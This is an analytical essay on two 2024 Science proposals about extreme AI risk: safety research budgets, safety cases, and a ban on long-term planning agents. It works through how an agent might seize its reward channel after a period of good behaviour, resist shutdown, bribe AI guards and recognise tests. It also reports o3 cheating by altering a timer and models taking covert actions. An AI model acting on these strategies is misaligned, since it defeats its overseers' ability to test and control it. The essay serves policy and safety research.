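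The estimate that spending triples each year has held up moderately well. It comes from a 2023 estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which came out the same month as the Science article, put the growth lower, at 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Over six years, spending rises about 190-fold at that rate and about 730-fold if it triples each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year. But the writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's cost estimates for individual models on *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, and finds that the most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, whereas tripling would have meant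 a nearly fortyfold rise. Poleg's chart leaves out models for which Epoch has no estimate, so it may miss the most expensive runs.

The chip figure was slightly low. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The figure of 2.5 for algorithms has the weakest support. It comes from a 2022 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on computer vision, whereas the Science article is about general-purpose systems, which developers mostly build on language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) allows an indirect check. The price of a given benchmark score from frontier models has fallen 5 to 10 times a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and sellers competed. Dividing by Epoch's figure of 1.49 for hardware leaves a fall of roughly 3.4 to 6.7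 times a year for algorithms and competition together. These prices are for running finished models, not training them, so they cannot confirm the 2.5 figure, but they give no reason to think it was too high.

Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that spending cannot triple for long by arguing that technology companies have enough cash to scale up training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. They cite Alphabet's $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022, and estimates that GPT-4 cost from $50 million to over $100 million. A hundredfold increase would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which companies can clearly afford. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A thousandfold increase would cost $50 billion to $100 billion or more, which could use most of Alphabet's reserve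 on a single model. If spending tripled every year from GPT-4 onwards, it would reach that level in about 2029, so cash reserves can sustain the trend until roughly the end of this decade. Progress in the 2030s would need another source, such as revenue from AI products, better algorithms or AI systems that do AI research.

A more basic objection is that computing power is only an input, and a tenfold increase in it does not show how much closer a system is to human performance. Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. This is evidence against the idea that progress was about to stall when the article came out, although no score on the index corresponds to human-level performance.

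The forecast is also very loose. In the University of Oxford's press release, co-author Jeff Clune said that a breakthrough in self-improving AI "could happen any month", while the article allows until the end of the 2030s. It will be a long time before anyone can show such a forecast to be wrong. This matters less for planning, because a government that needs ten years to build a competent regulator would have to start now on either timetable.

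### How a system could get the wrong goal

Somebody could give a system a harmful goal on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues think well-meaning developers could also do so by accident during training. Developers use a reward signal, a score that rises when the system does what they want. The score rarely captures everything they want, and the system may learn to raise it in ways that defeat its purpose. Training also never covers every situation, so a system may learn a goal that happens to match the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards.

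Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose 2022 paper the article cites, produced this second failure in a video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that always sat at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but usually ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

Such a failure is easy to see and fairly easy to fix, and companies have good reason to fix it because customers will not pay for software that does something else. But market pressure only corrects faults that somebody notices. In a 2024 paper that the article also cites, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, their experiment is evidence that safety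 training can miss a hidden goal, but not that one will arise by accident. Much of the disagreement about this step is over how often hidden goals would arise by accident, which neither experiment settles.

### Whether people could stop it

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people could lose control of AI. A system might resist human control by winning people's trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers and copying itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do. Or competition might lead people to hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

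The Science article cites *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), three of whose four authors also signed the article. The 2017 paper analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person might switch it off by mistake. A robot that is unsure what the person wants does better to wait, because the person's decision is useful information. A system could therefore resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, if it is confident in the wrong goal.

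The comparison with worms is less convincing than it looks, because a worm is small and runs on ordinary computers, whereas the most advanced models need specialised chips in a limited number of data centres, where the owners can cut the power. The research the authors cite on self-copying was also fairly reassuring at the time. Megan Kinniment and colleagues gave agents built on 2023 models tasks relevant to acquiring resources and spreading, and the agents completed only the easiest.

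Both reassurances weaken with time. Kinniment's results apply to the models of that year. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. If prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost between $10 and $40 in two years. More machines would then be able to run a given system, and its operators would have more places to search.

The gradual handover is harder to answer because it does not require a system to hide or resist. A bank that has replaced most of its staff with AI agents could still switch them off, but it would have to stop trading. Its managers would probably hesitate, particularly if the evidence of a problem was ambiguous.

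### The lag in research and rules

Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety, which was about right when they wrote it. They draw partly on the Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, which was still about 2% because the rest of the field was growing too. ETO uses a deliberately broad definition of safety that includes work on gender bias and data poisoning, so the share that concerned extreme risk must have been smaller.

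The 2% figure is now out of date at the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, with fairness and general reliability in separate categories. Safety papers made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS. This is a fivefold rise in three years, on a narrower definition of safety than ETO's. Conference papers are only part of the literature, however. ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024 imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, but without a matching total for AI research, they do not show whether the 2% share has changed.

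The growth has also been uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The subjects closest to the article's worst case have far fewer papers, with 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control, the study of how to use a system safely without trusting it.

Counting papers may understate the work done on AI safety, because companies do safety work that they never publish, and some research that makes models more capable also makes them safer, for instance by teaching them to follow instructions more accurately. Bengio and colleagues accept that larger models are better in some respects, but they expect oversight to become harder because more capable systems are better at producing false output that convinces their overseers. Unpublished work is also of little use to competitors facing the same problem,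 and outsiders cannot check it.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives some credit to China, the United States, the European Union and Britain, which had all issued guidelines or rules for AI by May 2024, but objects that many of these were voluntary and left out military systems and systems still in development. The University of Oxford's release compares the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is a poor comparison, since the FDA oversees food and medicine for a whole country and the institute dealt with a handful of companies. It is better to compare the institute's annual budget with the cost of training a single model, GPT-4, since the budget was a fifth of the lower estimate of that cost.

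### Preparing before there is proof

The authors conclude that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early. A simple inequality shows what this depends on. Preparation is worth its cost C if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of that probability that preparation removes, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. If p is 1% and r is 10%, preparation is worthwhile when the loss would be more than 1,000 times the cost. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with other colleagues, defends this way of thinking: an improbable event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, and losing control of AI could be as severe as human extinction.

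But extinction makes L so large that the inequality would justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable catastrophe. The burden of these measures may also be substantial. The authors expect AI to help cure diseases and raise living standards, so rules that delay it would harm people. Rules written early may also be designed for systems that nobody ends up building.

Bengio and colleagues answer much of this by proposing policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. If the sceptics are right about the pace, the strict rules never apply, and the main cost is writing them and employing people who can test for the milestones. This is a good reply to people who doubt that powerful AI is coming soon, but not to those who expect it to arrive and be harmless, because the rules would take effect anyway.

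### The research agenda and the one-third target

The article has two lists of research problems. Progress on the first would make AI systems safer. Progress on the second would help governments regulate them and limit the damage when safety measures fail.

| Purpose | Problem | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer systems | Oversight and honesty | Checks that a capable system cannot get past with false but convincing output |
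| Safer systems | Robustness | Predictable behaviour in new situations, which larger models do not always show |
| Safer systems | Interpretability and transparency | An understanding of how large models reach decisions, beyond trial and error |
| Safer systems | Inclusive development | Ways to reduce bias and reflect the values of the many groups that AI affects |
| Safer systems | Emerging failures | Defences against problems known mainly from theory or the laboratory, such as a system that seizes control of its own reward signal |
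| Regulation and damage limitation | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Tests that can rule a capability out as well as detect it |
| Regulation and damage limitation | Testing alignment | Ways to learn how a system would use its capabilities, even if it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Regulation and damage limitation | Risk assessment | Methods that account for how a system interacts with the society around it |
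| Regulation and damage limitation | Resilience | Defences against AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyberattacks and biological threats |

Bengio and colleagues argue that more research is likely to help with these problems because few people have tried to solve them, though they do not promise that it will solve them in time. They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on these problems and on ethical use, the target that AAAS's press release misstated.

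The authors do not derive the one-third figure. They describe it as comparable to spending on capabilities, but if the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much. In the Oxford release, co-author Gillian Hadfield called a third "the minimum". The figure is best understood as a round number that signals a large shift in priorities, and people can reasonably argue for a quarter or a half.

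Deciding what counts as AI safety research is harder. ETO found no widely accepted standard and had to write its own definition. Under the authors' wording, a company could probably reach a third by relabelling work it would do anyway. For example, stopping a chatbot from insulting customers is a form of ethical use. Funders could prevent this by tying the target to the problems in the table and publishing what they spend on each. The authors also suggest that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. For instance, a promise to buy the first reliable tool for detecting hidden goals would give companies a reason to develop it.

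### Access, safety cases and the burden of proof

The authors want regulators to know about advanced models long before release. Developers would register them, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and governments would monitor large supercomputers. Outside auditors would get on-site access from the start of development. They could inspect the model's internal workings, known as "white-box" access, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack, for example, and so show whether it has the skill. An auditor who can only ask questions might take the refusal as a sign that the model is safe.

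White-box access conflicts to some extent with another of the article's recommendations, that the most capable systems have security strong enough to resist state-backed hackers. Each additional person with access to a model's internals increases the risk of a leak. On-site access reduces this risk because auditors would not need to take a copy away, but small auditing firms would find it expensive.

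Even a thorough audit can miss a dangerous ability, because tests can show that a model has one but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails one version of a task may succeed at a slightly different version, or with better tools. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that decisions that depend on a model staying below some danger level need a wide safety margin, and that regulators should put the burden of proving a powerful system safe on its developers.

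The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If the regulator has to prove danger, the company can release the model anyway, but if the company has to prove safety, it can't. Most countries already place this burden on drug manufacturers, which need evidence from trials before they can sell a medicine.

Developers would meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft systems, medical devices and defence software already write them. A safety case for an AI model might work as follows:

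- The developer identifies a hazard, for example that the model helps criminals to shut down a power grid.
- It makes a claim specific enough for somebody to refute, such as that the model cannot complete such an attack on a realistic copy of a grid's network, even after fine-tuning for the purpose.
- It provides test results, describes its safeguards and estimates the risk that remains.
- Government experts and outside auditors look for gaps in the argument and run their own tests.
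- The regulator compares the remaining risk with a limit that the government has set, and the developer is liable if its claims later turn out to be false.

The authors think this approach can win support from people who disagree about the future of AI, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. Joshua Clymer and colleagues explain in a 2024 paper, which the article cites, that the simplest safety case for a model is that it is incapable of causing a disaster. Once a model is capable of causing one, its developer has to show that safeguards would contain it or that it can be trusted, and both are much harder to establish.

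Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would be under similar pressure to assume that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues address this directly by calling for auditors, independent tests and liability, but auditors would need to understand the system nearly as well as its developer does. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can build that expertise quickly, which is one of their reasons for putting the burden of showing safety on companies.

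### If-then commitments and the power to halt

Legislation takes years, so the authors ask large AI companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. A company promises to take specific safety measures if it finds a dangerous capability, specified in advance, in one of its systems. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen until the model's safeguards have survived attacks by outside experts. The advantage is that the company decides before it has a finished product to sell and competitors to worry about.

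An if-then commitment can fail because the company's tests miss the capability, because the company sets the threshold too high, or because it rewrites the promise when the threshold gets close. The article calls for commitments that are detailed and open to independent scrutiny, which would help with the first two problems. To guard against rewriting, it proposes that regulators use the best commitments as a basis for standards that apply to every company, since a promise is much harder to withdraw once it has become law.

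"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that voluntary measures would not be enough for exceptionally capable future systems, especially ones that could escape human control. Governments should be ready to license the development of such systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, control who has access to them, and halt development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear. These powers would last until adequate protections are ready. The paper calls for governments to build this capacity now, which is sensible even for people who hope that nobody ever uses it, because an official who wants to halt a training run has to know that it is happening, where the computers are and what the model can do. That depends on registration, monitoring and audits, which take years to set up.

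The weakness of a government halt on AI development is that it applies only within that government's territory, so a company or rival state elsewhere could carry on. Bengio and colleagues want national regulators to be able to make international agreements, which Sheila McIlraith, a co-author, compared in the Oxford release to existing agreements on nuclear and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues do not say what a country should do if others refuse. They also do not define "worrying capabilities", the phrase on which a decision to halt would depend.

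### From the preprint to the published article

Bengio and colleagues released the first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, on 24 October 2023, according to CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that Stuart Russell founded. The first AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England eight days later. The Science article came out on the eve of the second summit, in Seoul. Bengio and colleagues had also revised the preprint between the first version and the Science article, and the recommendations became more demanding each time.

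| | First preprint, October 2023 | Revised preprint | Science, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 24 | 24 | 25, with Trevor Darrell added |
| Yearly growth figures | None | None | Training investment, chips and algorithms |
| Research problems | Five in one list | Six, with inclusive development added | Nine in two lists |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | Companies must show that risks stay acceptable | The same, through safety cases |
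| Outside access to models | Regulators, before deployment | Regulators, before deployment | Auditors, from the start of development, including white-box access |
| Link between rules and capabilities | Standards that depend on capabilities | Standards that depend on capabilities | Requirements that tighten or relax automatically |
| Emergency powers | Pause development | Halt development and deployment, restrict autonomy | Halt development and deployment, restrict autonomy |

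All three versions include the demand for a third of AI R&D budgets and the if-then commitments, but the argument for acting early changed. In the preprints, the authors compared AI with climate change, which took governments decades to confront. In *Science*, they relied instead on the claim about the costs of being unprepared.

Much of the added detail is probably due to events between the summits. In October 2023 the authors could write that no comparable governance frameworks existed for AI. By May 2024, governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the White House had issued an executive order on AI, and the EU had nearly finished its AI Act. A general call for regulation was no longer enough, so the authors had to explain what was missing from these measures. In the Oxford release, co-author Philip Torr asked for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

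The authors also changed how they wrote about consensus. The preprint's abstract calls it a "short consensus paper", although another copy of the 2023 text has "short commentary". The Science abstract says there is a lack of consensus about how to manage extreme risks. Both can be true, since 25 people can agree on a plan that the rest of their field disputes. It is less clear how closely all 25 read the final text. A co-author who posts on the Alignment Forum as JanB recalled, with some uncertainty, that the other authors did not have another round of approval for the last edits. He was explaining why the author list still included a man who could not have approved them, apparently Daniel Kahneman, who died in March 2024.

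## The 2024 Science proposal to ban some long-term planning agents

Six weeks before *Science* published the article on managing extreme AI risks, it published *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a shorter and stricter proposal by Cohen and colleagues. Three of its five authors also signed the later article. The proposal asked governments to forbid developers from building certain long-term planning agents. The later article would let developers proceed with a powerful model once they had a convincing safety case, but the earlier proposal concerns systems for which nobody could make such a case because the safety tests would not work.

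The paper's term for these systems is long-term planning agents (LTPAs). Michael Cohen, the lead author, defined the term in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. Software that compares business strategies by their expected profit over ten years would qualify. A chatbot that only imitates how a person would continue a text would not, because it does not choose its words for their effect on a distant goal.

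Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises a reward has a reason to take away people's ability to withhold it, and could succeed if it is capable enough. They say tests are unlikely to reveal this in advance, and conclude that developers should not build such agents above some level of capability and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

### The incentive to remove people

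In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones increase its reward. Even if the reward captured everything the developers wanted, it would have to reach the program through something physical, such as a sensor, a file or a person at a keyboard, and the program may be able to take control of that channel.

The numbers in this example are not from the article. Suppose an agent will act for 1,000 steps and can receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each. If it complies with its operators, it receives 0.7 per step, or 700 in total. It could instead try to seize the channel that delivers its reward. If it succeeds, it gives itself 1 per step, or 1,000 in total. If it fails, the operators shut it down and it gets nothing. If its chance of success is p, the attempt yields 1,000p on average, which is more than 700 when p exceeds 0.7.

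Giving the agent the full reward of 1 for good behaviour removes the incentive for seizure only if the agent is sure that the rewards will continue. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each step that the operators switch it off for good, perhaps to install a newer model. Compliance then has an expected reward of about 100 over the 1,000 steps, and seizure is better for the agent if p exceeds 0.1. If the same agent cared only about the next ten steps, compliance would have an expected reward of about 9.6 out of a possible 10, and seizure would be better only if p exceeded 0.96. The threshold depends heavily on the agent's horizon, which is a good reason for a rule to single out long-term planning.

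The agent can also do better by behaving perfectly at first and seizing the channel later. Suppose it again receives a reward of 0.7 a step, and its chance of success is 50% now but it expects a 90% chance after 100 more steps, when its operators will have given it more access. Its expected total reward is 500 if it seizes the channel immediately, 700 if it complies throughout, and 880 if it complies for 100 steps and then seizes the channel.

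Planners that receive no reward signal have a similar incentive, because an agent that aims to raise profits over ten years can't do so after somebody switches it off. This does not mean that every LTPA is dangerous. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but he claims that nobody has a solid understanding of how to build one of those.

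### The 2022 paper behind the argument

The technical argument comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, AI Magazine, August 2022). It assumes that the agent's goal is specified correctly, which makes the result more troubling. In its thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward.

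The agent has to work out what determines its reward. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit all its past data because the two numbers have always matched. A curious agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis, and the agent goes on to maximise the number the camera sees, regardless of how good the world is.

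The argument that this experiment would end in disaster rests on six assumptions. Cohen went through them in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* and was fairly open about where each might fail.

| Assumption | A case in which it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as people do | A narrow system that learned one fixed task |
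| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An unusually cautious agent of a kind that Cohen has designed |
| It does not dismiss in advance the idea that reward comes from the signal itself | A chess program, for which "I win, I get reward" is a far simpler explanation |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some sequence of its actions would lead to a takeover | An agent in a sealed room |
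| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible | An agent only slightly more capable than its opponents |

The argument that camera tampering could lead to human extinction depends on the agent always having a reason to use more energy. In an article for a general audience, republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Marcus Hutter pointed out that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human might always damage the camera. The agent can make this a little less likely by spending more energy on protection. People also need energy, including to grow food, and would be competing for it with something much more capable.

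This step is weaker than the first because it requires an agent that will use any amount of energy to raise its chance of perfect reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. An agent that stopped at "good enough" would leave people most of the planet. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several ways engineers could try to build such agents, along with their biggest concerns about each. The approaches include short horizons, aversion to risk, imitation of people, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

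Cohen has proposed a short-horizon design in which an agent and a human operator work together in a sealed room, and the agent is designed to maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens. The agent may flatter or mislead the operator, but it has no incentive to use the operator to change the outside world, because changes there would come too late to affect its reward. As discussed in the Center for AI Policy interview, such an agent would be less useful to a business because a person would have to carry every result out of the room.

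The policy proposal was much more tentative in 2022. Cohen and Hutter suggested in one sentence that "perhaps" governments could ban agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans. They also hoped that few enough organisations were working on advanced reinforcement learning for someone to persuade them to do something safer. By April 2024 the ban was the core proposal and covered long-term planners in general.

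### Whether trained language models maximise reward

The most common technical objection is that training by reward does not produce a system that wants reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this case in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the model need not ever observe or represent the reward. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Cohen for Hear This Idea, compared this training with dog breeding. A breeder who always breeds from the best sheepdog in the litter gets dogs that herd sheep well, and none of the dogs needs to know that the breeder exists.

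Cohen replied that this works only for tasks that stay the same. An agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, can't know in advance what counts as success in the next one, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal. The agent can in principle tamper with that observation, whatever it is. He also found it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without in some sense trying to get it.

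Moorhouse then raised human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants yet produced people who use contraception. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have actually lived, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations, including a world with sperm banks, and correct it before they arise. This explains why future training might be more thorough than evolution, but it doesn't show that training would produce a system that cares about reward itself, because a system that cared about doing its tasks well could score just as highly.

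The 2022 argument doesn't fit today's language models well. Developers usually stop updating a model's weights before release, so in daily use the model receives no reward that anyone could withhold. Cohen described language models to the Center for AI Policy as a kind of "unholy hybrid" because they were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their strength from imitating human text. He thinks pure imitators are fairly safe, however good they become, because an excellent imitation of a person is only about as effective as a person.

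That interview took place on 6 September 2024. Six days later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. So the part of the hybrid that worried Cohen has grown since the proposal was published. There is also evidence that such models sometimes pursue a high score instead of doing the task as intended. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, the model was asked to make a program faster but altered the timer instead. On a broader set of software tasks, where the model usually could not see the scoring code, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs.

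Altering a timer is quite similar to putting paper in front of a camera, but it falls far short of planning over years to protect the timer from human interference. These results also don't show that o3 had a goal that lasted beyond the task. The incentive premise is therefore sound for an idealised agent but unproven for language models, though there is probably more evidence for it now than in April 2024.

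### Whether a capable agent could succeed

In the second premise, Cohen and colleagues claim only that a capable enough agent could escape control. Cohen told Hear This Idea that agents could plausibly take another 80 years to become that advanced, though he thought this unlikely. He also argued that an agent would have to succeed completely, because people would shut it down after any visible half-measure.

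This would leave the world without warning only if the agent had good judgement. Real systems make mistakes, and o3 cheated in ways that METR's staff could see. Weaker agents may well make clumsy attempts first, but it is unclear whether people would respond by stopping development.

Cohen thinks using other AI systems as guards fails if the guards are reinforcement learners too, because a much more advanced agent can offer every guard the maximum reward forever for not raising the alarm, and the developers can't offer more than that. Moorhouse asked about two equally advanced agents, one of which gains whenever the other loses. Cohen answered that this balance would be unstable, since either agent might gain a small advantage, for example by persuading people to distrust its rival.

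The bribery argument is strong against guards that act only to maximise reward but much weaker against guards that imitate people. Cohen accepts imitators as guards and compares a hierarchy of them overseeing one another to an ordinary human organisation. A developer could also block messages from the agent to its guards, but the guards would still have to read the agent's work, which could contain an offer of a bribe.

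### Why tests may not reveal the danger

Testing whether an agent would escape requires giving it a chance to escape, which is dangerous if the chance is real. A fake chance works only if the agent believes it is real, and an agent that recognises the test has good reason to behave well until its developer releases it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that even hundreds of papers showing that such tests work on the most advanced agents of the day would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised a test.

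Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that an agent could also pass tests by behaving harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use, or by misbehaving only when its supervisors are not looking. Osogami accepts the Science proposal's premise about testing but uses it to support a different rule.

In 2024 this premise rested mostly on reasoning. Since then, researchers have measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and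 perfect judgement scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

The study shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or that they then behave differently. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested models in more than 180 environments for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that its user would want. They then trained OpenAI's models to read and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

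Some of the thirtyfold fall may come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and the training made such remarks more common. To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning so that it did or did not refer to a test, then let the model continue from there. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test and more when they did not. The experiment does not establish how much of the fall is due to better recognition of tests.

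The problem worsened with later models. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, Apollo Research found that the model remarked on a possible test in 58% of its scenarios, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's own automated audits found such remarks in about 13% of transcripts, so the rate depends heavily on how artificial the scenarios look. In early 2026 Apollo Research examined a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way and gave no formal assessment.

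These results all bear on the testing premise. They don't directly support the incentive premise, because a model may recognise a test and have nothing to hide. They also don't show that tests are already useless, since o3 gave itself away in 13% of cases. As long as models write down their suspicions, testers can discount the affected runs. A model that suspected a test without writing it down would be harder to deal with, and developers could easily produce one by penalising such remarks in training.

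Researchers have also tried to make tests work on models that recognise them. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in one style when it seemed to be in a test and in another otherwise. By adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, they got it to use its ordinary style even when the prompt contained clear signs of a test. OpenAI has tried having new models answer the last message in real past conversations, which look like ordinary use.

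Either method could improve checks for lying or careless work, but neither solves the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. Hua and colleagues knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had put it there. Old conversations contain no opportunity to escape human control, and if OpenAI added one, the conversation would no longer be real. The testing premise is therefore the best supported of the three, at least for systems more capable than today's.

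### How to judge "sufficiently capable"

If tests are unreliable, regulators can't wait for an agent to show a dangerous ability before deciding that it has one. Cohen and colleagues therefore want regulators to judge an agent by the resources used to train it. As Osogami quotes them, a system counts as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources "to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities", so regulators would not need to be certain that it has them.

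Cohen described the procedure to the Center for AI Policy. Regulators would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce those capabilities, and prohibit long-term planners above that level. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt at any size. He admitted that the rule would stop some harmless agents, but said that research on which agents are dangerous would reduce the number of harmless ones banned.

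The limit is hard to estimate. Cohen suggested a training run of "10 to the 20 something" operations as a possible limit, then said it might be 10 to the 30 something. Osogami's figures help show how wide that range is. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of model parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A limit of 10²⁶ would be less than three times that, and a limit of 10³⁰ would be more than 25,000 times that.

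Any fixed limit on training compute would also go out of date. If training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient every year, as estimated in the May 2024 article, a capability that takes 10²⁸ operations today will take about 10²⁶ in five years. The limit would have to fall steadily, and eventually it would cover training runs that many universities and companies could do on their own computers.

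Osogami's main objection is that an agent's ability no longer comes only from training. A reasoning model gives better answers when it computes for longer during use, so two agents with the same training may differ greatly in ability. He does not think regulators can fix this by also limiting computation during use. The effect of that computation on ability is less well understood than the effect of training computation, several operators may run copies of an agent at once, and an agent can store the results of one run for use in the next. If an agent keeps learning during use, training and use are no longer separate.

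Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100, and so on. Regulators can count actions without understanding the model. But the rule relies on a record of good behaviour, which a patient agent would build up, as the example with 880 points showed. Osogami himself warns about agents that wait for a particular date. His rule is therefore better at preventing accidents than at stopping deliberate deception.

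*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes that regulators measure and limit agency, which it treats as separate from intelligence. Agency is closer than computing power to what worries Cohen and colleagues. A very knowledgeable system with no persistent goals would pass, but a less knowledgeable one that pursued a goal stubbornly might not. The drawback is that agency has to be measured, and a system that can recognise a test might appear less stubborn than it is.

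The banned class is also hard to define. According to *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, there is no consensus on what an "agent" is, and systems differ by degree in how complex their goals are and how independently they plan. The report contrasts an assistant with a "CEO-AI" that runs a company alone, and a legal limit would have to fall somewhere between them. The definition of an LTPA also depends on what an algorithm is "designed" to do, so a company could claim that it designed its product to follow instructions and that long-term planning was a side effect.

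A usable version of the threshold probably needs to combine three measures. Computing power would decide which developers must talk to the regulator, the training method would decide whether a system is a planner, and capability tests would catch systems that fall below the computing limit. Test results could bring a system under the ban but could not exempt it. Even this is ambitious, given that Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned when it invited grant applications for early 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected.

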